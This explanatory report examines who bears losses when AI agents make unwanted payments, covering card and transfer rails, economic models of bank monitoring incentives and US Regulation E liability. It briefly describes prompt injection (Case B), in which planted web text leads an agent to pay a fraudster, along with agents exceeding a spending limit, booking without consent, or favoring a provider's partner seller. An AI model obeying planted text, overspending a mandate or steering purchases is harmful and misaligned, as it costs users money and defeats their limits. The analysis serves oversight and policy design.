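# How loss-allocation rules shape the incentives of banks and platforms to police AI agents

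## What can go wrong when an AI agent pays, and who stands between it and the money?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user without the user approving each step. Some agents now spend money by booking travel, ordering groceries and buying data from other programs. When an agent makes a payment its user did not want, the loss may fall on the user, the user's bank, the seller, the seller's bank or the company that runs the agent. Loss-allocation rules determine who bears it. These rules come from statutes, contracts and the private rulebooks of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. They also affect how closely anyone watches the agents, since a firm that has to cover unwanted payments has a reason to look for them.

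Legislators and card networks wrote most of these rules for people who approve each payment themselves. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, explains that a customer who uses an agent gives permission in advance, with conditions attached, and takes no active part at the moment of payment. According to Davidovic and Tourpe's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, most payment regimes require a payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder, and an agent's individual purchases may match no such instruction. Agents are also less predictable than the systems that carry their payments, because the same request to an agent can produce different results on different days.

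### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to Denver on Friday for no more than $400. Once recorded, that instruction is the agent's mandate, which sets what the agent may buy and how much it may spend.

The agent provider, the company that supplies and runs the agent, pays for the computing. It can recover that cost through subscriptions, referral fees from merchants, advertising and the sale of customer data, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. Some providers also take a cut of each completed sale, so they earn no fee on a purchase they stop. OpenAI introduced a 4% fee in early 2026 on purchases that its agent completed, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. Landymore reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) that Meta is counting on transaction fees to cover the cost of Muse, the free agent it launched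 in September.

The next party is the seller, an airline or travel marketplace that earns a margin or commission on the ticket. If the seller supports a commerce protocol, its system gives the agent a checkout built for software. Otherwise the agent opens the ordinary web pages and fills in the forms as a human would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts agent orders at the shops the fraud-prevention company serves, found that 80% of agent orders went through ordinary pages in the week of Black Friday, up from 15% in early September, before Muse arrived. A shop may not know that an order placed through its ordinary pages came from an agent.

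An AI agent needs a credential to pay. Some users give it their card number, and JPMorgan Chase now blocks purchases made this way, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A safer design puts a wallet between the agent and the card. *Enable agents to spend*, a developer guide from the payment processor Stripe, describes how its Link wallet works. The agent requests a specific amount for a specific seller, the customer approves, and Link returns a single-use credential, so the agent never gets the real card number. Muse pays through Link. Where a shop does not accept Link, the wallet issues Muse a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. Stripe says the user approves the total in the chat every time.

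Konrad reported in *Data* (2026) that about 200 agents were using Link by October. Not all of them need to ask for approval so often. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also describes a looser setting, in which the user approves a budget and leaves the rest to the agent. The mandate for the $400 flight is of this kind.

Say the agent finds a seat for $380. The merchant passes the card details to its acquirer, the bank that takes card payments for it, often through a processor such as Stripe. The acquirer decides which merchants to sign up, pays them for their sales and keeps a percentage. It sends the payment request over the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The network writes the rules that bind both banks and charges them fees. Within a second or two, the issuer checks the available credit, runs its fraud models and approves or declines the payment.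 It collects the interchange fee, a share of the price deducted from what the merchant receives, and earns interest from customers who carry a balance.

A card payment is approved quickly, but the money moves later and can be returned. If the user successfully disputes a charge, a chargeback reverses it and moves the loss from the issuer to the acquirer, and usually on to the merchant. The Consumer Bankers Association says interchange fees help pay for chargebacks and for the card networks' promise that cardholders owe nothing for unauthorized payments. A payment is unauthorized if it is made without the account holder's authority, though what counts as authority depends on the rule.

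Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. The agent works out what the user wants in the intent layer, fixed rules decide whether the payment may proceed in the authorization layer, and the money moves in the settlement layer. They offer this as a design principle, and real systems do not always follow it. They are concerned about a probabilistic system making irreversible payments without proper controls in between. Public supervision of the parties involved is also uneven. Regulators examine large banks, while agent providers and merchants are subject to enforcement but not to regular examinations.

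A bank transfer involves fewer intermediaries than a card payment. The user's bank sends the money to the payee's bank, and no acquirer has signed the payee up as a merchant. Fees are much lower, but the user is also much less likely to get the money back. The Consumer Bankers Association rates chargeback rights and reversibility as "limited" on ACH, the US network for batch transfers between banks. There is even less protection on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. Payments on x402 settle at once, and the protocol has no mechanism for reversing them. Some people at the association's 2025 symposium feared a race to the bottom, and the white paper warns that agents seeking lower prices may send payments over unprotected routes without the customer understanding the trade-off.

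### Four ways to lose the money

The errand with the $400 limit can go wrong in four ways that matter for who pays.

- Case A: the agent exceeds its mandate. It finds nothing under $400 and buys a $900 seat from a real airline.
- Case B: a fraudster hijacks the agent. While comparing fares it opens a page containing text planted for AI agents to read, follows that text and pays the fraudster. The name for this technique is prompt injection.
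- Case C: a thief steals the credentials that the agent holds and spends the money himself.
- Case D: a fake shop deceives the agent. A convincing travel site offers the flight for $360, the agent pays, and no ticket ever comes.

For each rule in the later sections, we ask who bears the loss in each of these cases and who could have stopped the payment.

In Case A, the user gets a real ticket, the airline has no reason to suspect anything, and the issuer has little. The average travel order by an agent on Forter's network this autumn was $509, so a $900 airline charge would not stand out much. The limit therefore protects the user only if some firm enforces it before the payment leaves. A single-use card with a $400 ceiling would decline the $900 charge. A limit written only in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them, which it may not do. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable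 on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a meeting in June, considers an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. The participants also expected lawsuits soon over agents that run up large bills while legitimately pursuing what the user asked for.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the errant tool problem. One of their real examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They also explain that a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150 is legally required to pay the $50 difference. That rule doesn't work for software, which has no money or legal liability of its own, so the extra $500 for the flight has to fall on a person or a firm.

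In both cases B and D, a fraudster gets the money, and the user's bank might see the same kind of charge. In case B, the planted text replaces the user's instruction, while in case D the agent follows the instruction and stays within the price the user allowed, but misjudges the shop, as a person could. If the fraudster takes cards, an acquirer accepted him as a merchant and had a chance to turn him away. The agent provider also had a chance to stop the fraud when it decided which sites its agent may read and which sellers it may pay.

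Case C differs because the agent need not do anything wrong. The harm depends on what the thief finds, since a credential that works once, for one purchase, is worth very little compared with a card number.

"Misbehaving", when the word describes an agent, covers error, manipulation by outsiders, and the pursuit of a task beyond the limits the user set. It implies no bad intent. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) has examples of more than one kind. Users have reported agents acting without their consent, in one instance by booking a hotel. In a test by Visa, AI models failed to recommend a product that met the customer's needs in 42% of runs, and in more than half of those failures they recommended an unsuitable one anyway. (The test measured recommendations, which are a step short of payments, and Visa has its own agent-payment services to promote.)

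One harm falls outside the four cases. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but picks the $450 offer because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user pays too much and may never find out, but the payment stays within the mandate and reaches a real merchant, so neither bank has grounds to object.

### What agents pay for today

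AI agents still spend little money. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, Landymore writes, citing the *New York Times*. That is equal to roughly one dollar in every 2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. Agent orders are growing fast, however. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season, though the multiple is probably that high in large part because there were so few last year. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday, about two months after its launch, followed by xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%.

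Many people who use AI to shop don't trust it to pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

OpenAI ran into this gap early. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let US users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, with merchants on the e-commerce service Shopify to follow. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, between a dozen and about 30 of Shopify's millions of merchants were live by March 2026. In Forrester's survey that month, regular users of AI answer engines said completing a purchase was what they used them for least. OpenAI then withdrew the pilot in its original form. Its 24 March announcement, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), presents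 ChatGPT as a place to work out what to buy. TechInformed reported that, according to OpenAI, the first version had lacked flexibility and merchants could now use their own checkouts. Buying inside the chat did not end completely. OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, and the ChatGPT orders in Forter's count went through OpenAI's own commerce protocol.

Payments between programs are a separate market. Visa calls consumer purchases such as flights "macro" commerce and uses "micro" commerce for the small sums that one piece of software pays another for data or computing. With the data firm Artemis, it counted 109.6 million x402 transactions between the protocol's launch in May 2025 and 21 April 2026, worth $15.0 million once the analysts had taken out test and wash trades. That works out at about 14 cents each. (Visa's own summary puts the average at a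 fraction of a cent, which does not fit its totals.)

Activity on x402 fell from about 731,000 transactions a day in December 2025 to about 57,000 a day in February, according to Artemis data reported by BeInCrypto. The number of transactions had partly recovered by May, but CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts the adjusted dollar volume 77% below its November 2025 peak. The opening presentation at the Clifford Chance roundtable raised the possibility that incentives to use the protocol, more than real demand, had produced the early figures.

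## Why would a firm that bears the loss watch more closely?

When an agent's payment goes wrong, whoever caused the loss can rarely be made to repay it. Douglass (2009), in *An Examination of the Fraud Liability Shift*, assumes that the fraudster can't be reached, so one of the innocent parties has to bear the loss. This assumption fits Cases B, C and D reasonably well, but in Case A, where the agent buys a $900 seat despite a $400 limit, there is no fraudster. Legislators and card networks therefore have to choose among parties who mostly meant no harm. Economists who study law usually advise them to choose the one who could have prevented the loss.

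### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that three firms could each stop the $900 charge. The airline could phone every customer at $5 a call, the issuer could send a text message for 10 cents, and the wallet provider could put a $400 ceiling on the single-use card for less than a cent. The wallet provider is the least-cost avoider. If it has to pay for overspending, it will add the ceiling without anyone ordering it to.

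*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) compares strict liability, under which a party pays for losses whether or not it was careless, with the usual test for negligence, in which a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the accidents it would have avoided. Under the paper's test for strict liability, the court only has to decide which party is best placed to weigh those costs and act on the answer. That party then bears the losses and decides for itself which precautions are worth taking. This suits AI agents because courts have little experience of what a sensible check on an agent looks like, while a firm that handles millions of agents' payments can test different checks.

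Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this reasoning to payments in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), using three principles:

- Loss spreading puts the loss on the party that can share it out most cheaply. A bank can recover $900 through tiny charges to a million customers, while one household would feel it.
- Loss reduction puts the loss on the party that can lower losses at the least cost, including by inventing better precautions. This is Calabresi's idea.
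- Loss imposition favors rules that are cheap to apply. Arguing over whether a customer was careless can easily cost more than a $380 plane ticket, whereas a clerk can apply a fixed cap.

Facciolo (2008), in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, quotes the conclusion that the bank should bear the loss regardless of fault if only the bank can reduce it. If the customer can help too, the two should share the loss, also regardless of fault, with a low limit on the customer's part.

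According to Facciolo, the law professor Ronald Mann argued that technology and system design do most to reduce losses, and only the system's operator controls those. Mann thought the nuisance of disputing a charge would keep customers careful enough. Facciolo agrees up to a point but notes that customers can also stop repeated losses by reading their statements, which they often don't do. He cites a blogger who went through their late mother's account and found that a pornography site had taken $75 every month for five years. People who hand their shopping to an agent may well read their statements even less carefully.

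These principles nearly always favor the user over the bank, but they give less guidance on how a bank and an agent provider should share a loss. Both can spread losses over many customers, and which one can reduce the loss more cheaply depends on the case. In Case A, the agent provider knows about the $400 limit, and the bank may not. In Case D, a bank that sees a new merchant collect money from hundreds of strangers may spot the fake shop sooner than any agent.

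Mann and Belzley (2005), in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability*, argue that the internet made intermediaries more likely to be the least-cost avoiders. It made it easier to identify an intermediary behind a large class of transactions, lowered the cost of monitoring users, and made anonymous users harder to pursue. MacCarthy (2010), in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, objects to assigning liability on the basis of cost alone. He wants lawmakers to show that the market has failed, and then to weigh costs, benefits and fairness. MacCarthy had been a senior vice president at Visa, which would have borne some of the duties at issue, but his point is fair because even the cheapest precaution may cost more than it saves. His objection is stronger against the kind of rule he studied, which requires payment firms to block gambling or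 illegal drug sales whatever the cost, than against a rule that only makes a bank pay for losses. Under the second rule, the bank can pay for the losses when preventing them would cost more.

A bank that stops someone else's wrongdoing is acting as a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) sets four conditions under which the law should impose liability on people who did not commit the misconduct but might have prevented it. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer. The gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to step in. It must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather take his business elsewhere. And legal rules must be able to make it detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

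Penalties fail against software and against a fraudster in another country, but banks may already have their own reasons to watch closely. Mann and Belzley thought liability would add little against phishing and hacking because the market was already pushing intermediaries to fight them. They were more confident that payment firms could reliably stop wrongdoers, since a few firms handled most online payments and anyone they shut out had trouble finding another way to get paid. But a fraudster who can persuade an agent to pay in stablecoins over x402 has another way to get paid, without an issuer's approval.

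### How hard will a bank look?

A short formula shows how a bank's share of losses affects its monitoring. Let x be the amount of monitoring, c(x) its yearly cost, p(x) the number of bad payments that still get through, and L the loss on each. If the bank bears a share s of the losses, it chooses x to make

c(x) + s·p(x)·L

as small as possible. It keeps adding monitoring until the last dollar it spends saves it one dollar of its own losses. For everyone together, the best amount of monitoring makes c(x) + p(x)·L as small as possible, which is the same formula with s equal to 1. A bank that bears half the losses counts only half of what its monitoring saves, so it stops too early.

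A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 agent payments a year, including 1,000 bad ones of $400 each. It can do no monitoring, basic monitoring that costs $50,000 and stops half the bad payments, or thorough monitoring that costs $150,000 and stops 80% of them.

| Monitoring | Cost of monitoring | Remaining losses | Total cost to everyone | Cost to the bank if s = 10% | Cost to the bank if s = 50% | Cost to the bank if s = 100% |
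|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Basic | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Thorough | $150,000 | $80,000 | $230,000 | $158,000 | $190,000 | $230,000 |

Thorough monitoring has the lowest total cost, $230,000, but whether the bank chooses it depends on s, the bank's share of losses. Basic monitoring costs $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of losses, so it pays for itself only if the bank bears more than 25% of them. Thorough monitoring costs another $100,000 and prevents another $120,000, so the bank will upgrade only if it bears more than about 83%. Between 25% and 83%, increasing the bank's share doesn't change its choice, because it has only three options. Real banks can choose from more levels of monitoring, so their response would be smoother, but a small change in a loss rule could still have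 no visible effect.

The figures in the example are invented but not absurd. If the average payment were $218, the average agent order in Forter's count, losses would come to about 18 cents per $100 spent. *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms* (Creti and Verdier, 2011) gives a rate of 9.2 cents for US payment cards. It also cites a Federal Reserve survey in which issuers spent an average of 2.2 cents on fraud prevention and data security for each debit purchase approved by signature. Basic monitoring in the example costs 5 cents a payment and thorough monitoring costs 15, so the example assumes that checking agents is considerably more expensive than checking people was at the time of the survey.

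The formula leaves out a bank's other reasons to monitor. Customers who lose money may leave even if the law makes them bear the whole loss, so a bank's effective share is rarely zero. The formula also treats s as fixed, which is wrong when a bank's liability depends on what it knew, because monitoring can then raise its share.

*The Economics of Retail Payments Security* (Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, 2015) describes a real case that fits the theory. Many US card issuers did less than they could have to check who was making an online purchase, partly because merchants bore most of the fraud losses on such purchases. Economists call it moral hazard when one party takes more risk because another bears the loss. The case is an illustration, and the paper doesn't measure how much more the issuers would have done if they had borne a larger share of the losses.

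### When is it cheaper to refuse agents altogether?

So far the bank has had to accept agent payments. Suppose instead that it can refuse them, and that the bank earns 10 cents and users gain $1 on each payment. The bank then takes in $100,000 a year from agents. If it bears 25% of the losses and does no monitoring, its share of the losses is also $100,000. Basic monitoring costs $50,000 and reduces that share to $50,000, so the bank's total cost is the same. If the bank bears more than 25% of the losses, it loses money on agents however much it monitors, and is better off blocking them all.

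With these numbers, the bank never has a financial reason to choose monitoring. Below 25%, monitoring costs the bank more than it saves, and above 25%, blocking costs less than monitoring. Blocking deprives users of about $1 million a year in gains to avoid costs that thorough monitoring would have held to $230,000.

The bank blocks payments because it bears the losses and gets only a small part of the benefits. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver who owes nothing for accidents as long as he drives carefully will drive too much, because he ignores the accidents that even careful driving causes. The bank in the example errs the other way and allows too few payments, because it counts the losses in full but ignores most of what users gain.

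The bank could avoid blocking agents by charging more. A bank that bears every loss needs 23 cents a payment to cover thorough monitoring and the remaining losses. Users who gain $1 would pay the extra 13 cents if the bank could charge it. Blocking is therefore most likely where fees are low and hard to change, as on many bank transfers. An issuer that collects interchange on a $218 card purchase typically has more room to cover these costs, although it must also cover ordinary card fraud and its other services. A bank that blocks agents may also lose customers, who can get a card from another bank. The example shows that raising s is not enough by itself to ensure closer monitoring.

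A bank can also block selectively. On his blog, The Laboratorium (2023), the law professor James Grimmelmann presents a model of content moderation in which a platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. It can take the item down, leave it up or pay to find out. A bank with a fraud score has much the same choice. If it bears the whole loss, it gains 10 cents by approving a good payment and loses $400 by approving a bad one, so it will decline any payment with more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being bad. If we count the users' $1 instead of the bank's 10 cents, a payment is worth making up to a risk of 1 in 400. The bank declines every payment between those two risk levels, and at least 399 in every 400 of these are false declines, meaning the payment was legitimate. The bank also won't pay for much investigation, since it gains at most 10 cents by changing a decline into an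 approval.

### Will the firms bargain their way to the right rule?

The law's choice of who bears the loss may matter less than this suggests. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining takes little time or money, the parties will reach the efficient arrangement whoever bears the loss at first. Suppose the merchants in the monitoring example bear all $400,000. Thorough monitoring by the bank would save them $320,000 and cost the bank $150,000. They could pay the bank $200,000 to do it, and both sides would be better off.

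This might happen in card networks, since banks and merchants join by contract. Epstein and Brown (2008), in *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, argue that no public body is likely to have the information to design a better strategy against losses than private parties can. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, suggest that people might prefer a short menu of payment methods, each with its own default rules for losses. A buyer could then choose a method with strong protection when dealing with a stranger and a cheaper one when paying a regular supplier.

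Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, replies that nothing like Coase's bargain takes place because there are too many participants to negotiate. Instead, the most powerful party sets the terms. The loss often falls on the party least likely to leave when the cost rises (the most price inelastic), even if that party can do little about fraud. A shop that would lose half its customers by refusing cards will accept almost any share of the losses. Levitin also notes that nearly identical payment systems have different loss rules and security standards in different countries, so at least some of these arrangements are probably worse than they could be. He supports the federal caps on what US consumers pay for unauthorized card payments.

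Cooper and Zywicki, in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, offer another explanation for the differences between countries, which is that telecommunications were slower and more expensive in Europe. A shop there might not learn for hours or days whether the bank had approved a payment, so it made sense to check a chip and a PIN at the counter. In the United States, fast and cheap connections let the networks check each payment as it happened. When US networks later adopted chips, they used a liability shift, a rule that moved fraud losses to whichever side had not adopted chips. Cooper and Zywicki think this was efficient because each bank and merchant could compare its own fraud risk with its own cost of upgrading. They add that the right amount of fraud is more than zero, since a card secure enough to stop all of it would be too much trouble to use.

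They answer Levitin well on national differences but less well on power. A liability shift makes each firm compare costs, but the network still decides which security measure counts and who bears the loss if everyone complies. Bargains between firms can also leave other people out. Levitin (2015), in *Commentary*, gives the example of a data breach at one merchant that leads to fraud at other merchants and at banks that have never dealt with it. He doesn't think legislators are sure to do better, because he sees politics distorting public rules much as market power distorts the rules that firms make for themselves.

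He also sees a drawback to protecting consumers. People who never bear fraud losses have little reason to care about small differences in security, so they may choose a faster, less secure way to pay. The effect might be stronger with AI agents, which may pick the payment route themselves.

### What happens when merchants or platforms bear the loss?

Creti and Verdier's model helps show when Levitin is right. A single payment platform sets its fees and chooses how much of each fraud loss merchants will bear. Merchants then decide whether to accept the card and how much to spend on detecting fraud. If consumers bear none of the loss, a merchant spends until the cost of a little more detection equals its own share of the losses that detection prevents, the same rule the bank followed above. A larger share makes merchants spend more on detection, but it also leads some to stop accepting the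 card, much as the bank blocked agents.

If consumers bear some of the loss, merchants have another reason to invest in fraud detection. Shoppers are more willing to use a card at a shop they know to be careful, so a merchant may spend on detection even if it bears no fraud losses. Fully protecting consumers removes that reason, much as Levitin feared.

When consumers bear none of the loss and only merchants can prevent fraud, the platform puts as much of the loss as possible on merchants. This is also best for society, because merchants look harder for fraud and the platform responds by lowering its fees. The platform's interest can diverge from society's if the platform can also prevent fraud. It may then put more than the socially best share on merchants to capture what they gain from its own efforts, which is close to Levitin's complaint. The two interests also diverge if merchants are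 risk-averse. Money spent on detection is gone even when a fraud gets through, so a risk-averse merchant may respond to a larger share of the loss by spending less.

The condition that only merchants can prevent fraud looks wrong for agents, since issuers, wallets and agent providers all have ways to stop a bad payment. The model also covers only fraud by someone who uses another person's card without authority. That includes the stolen credential in Case C, but not the agent that overspends or the one that falls for a fake shop.

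*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies a problem closer to fake shops. In its model, safe and harmful firms want to reach users through a platform, which charges each firm a fee per interaction. The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising the fee until they leave, or by paying to audit firms and blocking the harmful ones it finds. If harmful firms have to pay in full for the damage they do, they stay away on their own and the platform doesn't need to be liable. Platform liability becomes relevant when those firms can't pay or can't be found.

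In an invented example of the model, a safe seller gains $20 from a sale, before paying the platform's fee, and does no harm. A fake seller gains $100, and half of its sales cause $400 of harm each, an average of $200 per sale. No seller ever pays damages. The platform can't charge more than $20, because the safe sellers would leave before the fake ones did. At that fee, and with no liability, it earns $20 from every fake sale and has no reason to audit anyone. Spier and Van Loo (2025) also find that real platforms can profit from bad actors, and argue that there is no economic case for a broad liability shield now that platforms can monitor automatically.

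Hua and Spier count everyone's gains, including the harmful seller's, so each fake sale costs society $100, which is the $200 of expected harm minus the seller's $100 gain. If the platform has to pay $240 toward each $400 of harm, it expects to pay $120 per fake sale. After its $20 fee, it expects to lose $100, the same as society, so it audits the right amount. If it has to pay the full $400, it expects to lose $180 per fake sale and audits too much. This is why Hua and Spier find that the best liability for a platform can be less than all of the harm the sellers leave unpaid.

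That result depends on counting the fake seller's profit as a benefit. This is reasonable for a seller of cheap but slightly dangerous batteries, since the business produces something, but it's hard to see why a thief's gain should count when his site takes $360 and sends no ticket. If we leave out the $80 he keeps after the fee, each sale costs everyone else $180, so full liability gives the platform the right incentive. The model therefore gives little reason to hold platforms less than fully liable in Case D. A better reason is the risk of blocking honest sellers. The basic model excludes that risk by assuming audits never mistake a safe firm for a harmful one, and Hua and Spier consider false positives only in an extension.

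Their result changes when users decide whether to buy, as they do on Amazon. If buyers can see how carefully the platform audits and take all the possible harm into account, a careless platform has to accept lower prices, so liability makes no difference to how much it audits. If buyers can't see the auditing, or don't consider all the harm, liability can make the platform safer. People who shop through agents seem much closer to the second case. They seldom know how an agent provider chooses which shops its agent may use, and may never see the shop.

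### What if a precaution takes two firms?

Calabresi's approach is simplest when one party can prevent the loss alone. Epstein and Brown, who favor leaving card security to contracts, think it highly unlikely that any one party is the cheapest avoider of card fraud. They want several parties along the payment chain to coordinate. Hayashi and colleagues call payment security a jointly produced good, because what one firm's effort achieves depends on the efforts of others. With encryption, for example, the payer's and payee's payment firms must adopt the same standard, and each may wait for the other to go first.

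The $400 limit in Case A raises the same problem. A bank can check a payment against the user's mandate only if the agent provider sends the mandate and the bank has built a system to read it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side's part costs $30,000 a year, and that together they would prevent $240,000 of the $400,000 in losses. Either part alone prevents nothing. If the bank bears every loss, the agent provider has no reason to send the mandate, so the bank has nothing to read. If the provider bears every loss, the bank has no reason to build the system. If they split the losses equally, each can avoid $120,000 in losses by spending $30,000, provided the other does its part.

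The split can be unequal. Each firm needs to bear just over 12.5% of the losses for its $30,000 to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the bank needed more than about 83% before it would monitor thoroughly. Taking the two problems separately, a rule that gave the bank 85% and the provider 15% would work for both. Cooter and Rubin recommended this kind of division between banks and customers, with most of the loss on one side and a small, definite part on the other. But if the agent provider also needed 83% before it would do its best work, no split could satisfy both firms, since the shares can't total more than 100%.

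Shared responsibility has another weakness. Hayashi and colleagues warn that when a payment passes through several defenses, some participants may rely on everyone else's. In a related argument, Andrew Tuch, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), argues that the law should treat the lawyers, bankers and accountants on the same corporate deal as "an interacting web of protection" instead of assuming that any one of them could prevent a fraud alone.

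A bank that bears all the losses could also pay the agent provider its $30,000 to send the mandate. That contract would be easy to write between one bank and one provider, but with thousands of issuers and many agent providers, it becomes the kind of bargaining that Levitin considers impossible. A card network can avoid this problem by writing one rule for all its members, but then the network decides who pays, and it would have to decide without good figures on fraud. Hayashi and colleagues observe that banks and merchants have reasons to under-report fraud, while companies that sell security products have reasons to exaggerate it.

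## Under US consumer law, who pays for an agent's unwanted payment?

Two federal laws determine how much of a consumer's loss a US bank must bear. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic transfers out of personal bank accounts, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the first through Regulation E and the second through Regulation Z, and publishes official comments on how to apply them. Congress and regulators wrote these rules with relatives, employees and thieves in mind, so who bears the loss from an AI agent's payment depends on how well the agent fits terms meant for people.

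### When does the bank have to pay?

An unauthorized transfer, as the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1693a* defines it, meets three conditions. Someone other than the consumer initiated it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the consumer received no benefit from it. The bank bears most of the loss from such a transfer. The consumer's share depends on how quickly she reports the problem, as Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains with worked examples:

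- She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft of her card or other means of access.
- She owes at most $500 if she takes longer.
- If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on what she owes for transfers made after the 60 days and before she reports.

Suppose a thief steals the debit card details that an agent holds, as in Case C, and the user finds out on Monday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the user calls the bank on Friday. She owes $50 of the first charge and $450 of the second, and the bank covers the other $200. If the thief instead spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150. These amounts come from an example in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*.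 The bank can charge her for Thursday's spending only if it shows that an earlier call would have prevented it.

The bank also has the burden of proof. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, it must show either that the transfer was authorized or that the conditions for charging the customer are met, so the bank pays if neither side can establish what happened.

A customer's carelessness does not increase what she owes for an unauthorized transfer. Someone who writes her PIN on her debit card owes no more than someone who memorizes it, according to the CFPB. A user who picked a careless agent provider therefore has the same protection against a thief as one who picked a careful provider. Some banks have rewritten their account terms to deal with agents, but no contract can raise the customer's liability for these transfers above the legal limits.

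### What if the user gave the agent her card?

The Act excludes some transfers from the definition, and the exclusion that matters most for agents covers a transfer by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" her access device, the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer granted. The consumer is then fully liable, without the $50 or $500 limit. If a user lends her brother a debit card to buy a $400 flight and he buys a $900 seat, she owes the whole $900. If the law treats an agent like the brother, she is also liable for the full payment in Case A.

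The exclusion ends once the consumer notifies the bank that the person may no longer make transfers, and any later ones count as unauthorized. Notice does little about an agent's first mistake, because the user usually learns of it after the money has gone. The exclusion also doesn't protect a bank when someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. According to *CFPB Issues Regulation E FAQs*, a summary by the credit-union trade group NAFCU, the CFPB confirmed that this covers a third party who tricks a customer into sharing account details. According to the National Law Review, the fraud rule has protected consumers who handed over the device voluntarily.

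The exclusion is in the statute as well as the regulation, so the CFPB can interpret it but only Congress can remove it.

### Can software be the "person" who received the card?

The exclusion applies to a "person", which the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits to people and organizations. An AI agent is neither, and the rule can be read in two ways.

On the reading that favors banks, the user furnished her card to the agent's provider, an organization whose software then exceeded the authority she gave. The law firm Goodwin, in its briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers disputes between users and banks largely settled. The firm says that someone who gives her payment credentials to another party, whether a person or an AI, has to bear the resulting losses. She doesn't bear them if she had already told the bank that she was withdrawing the authority, or if the bank broke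 its own security procedures. Goodwin adds that the law presumes such transfers are authorized. That may overstate the banks' position, since a bank would still have to prove that the user gave the agent her card.

On the reading that favors users, the exclusion covers only people and organizations, so it doesn't apply when a user types her card number into a piece of software. The CFPB's examples are relatives and co-workers, whom a user can instruct and ask to repay the money. She can't recover anything from an agent, which has no legal responsibility under existing US law (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). A court might also read the exclusion narrowly because Congress passed the Act to protect consumers. Lande, a lawyer who writes for banks, warns of a similar result in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), saying that banks may unwittingly end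 up covering the losses from agents' errors.

A problem with the users' reading is that a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If neither the agent nor the company behind it counts as that person, the user bought the $900 seat herself with a faulty tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, gives this argument some support. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that under the act, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did.

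To win, the user has to show that some other person made the payment and that she hadn't given that person her card. She can point to the fraudster in Case B, but in Case A she can point only to the agent provider, which got the card from her. The banks' reading therefore looks stronger for plain overspending, but no court has decided the question. Even the Consumer Bankers Association leaves it open, and law firm Baird Holm's *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare* finds "a mass of unanswered questions" about payments that exceed a user's limits.

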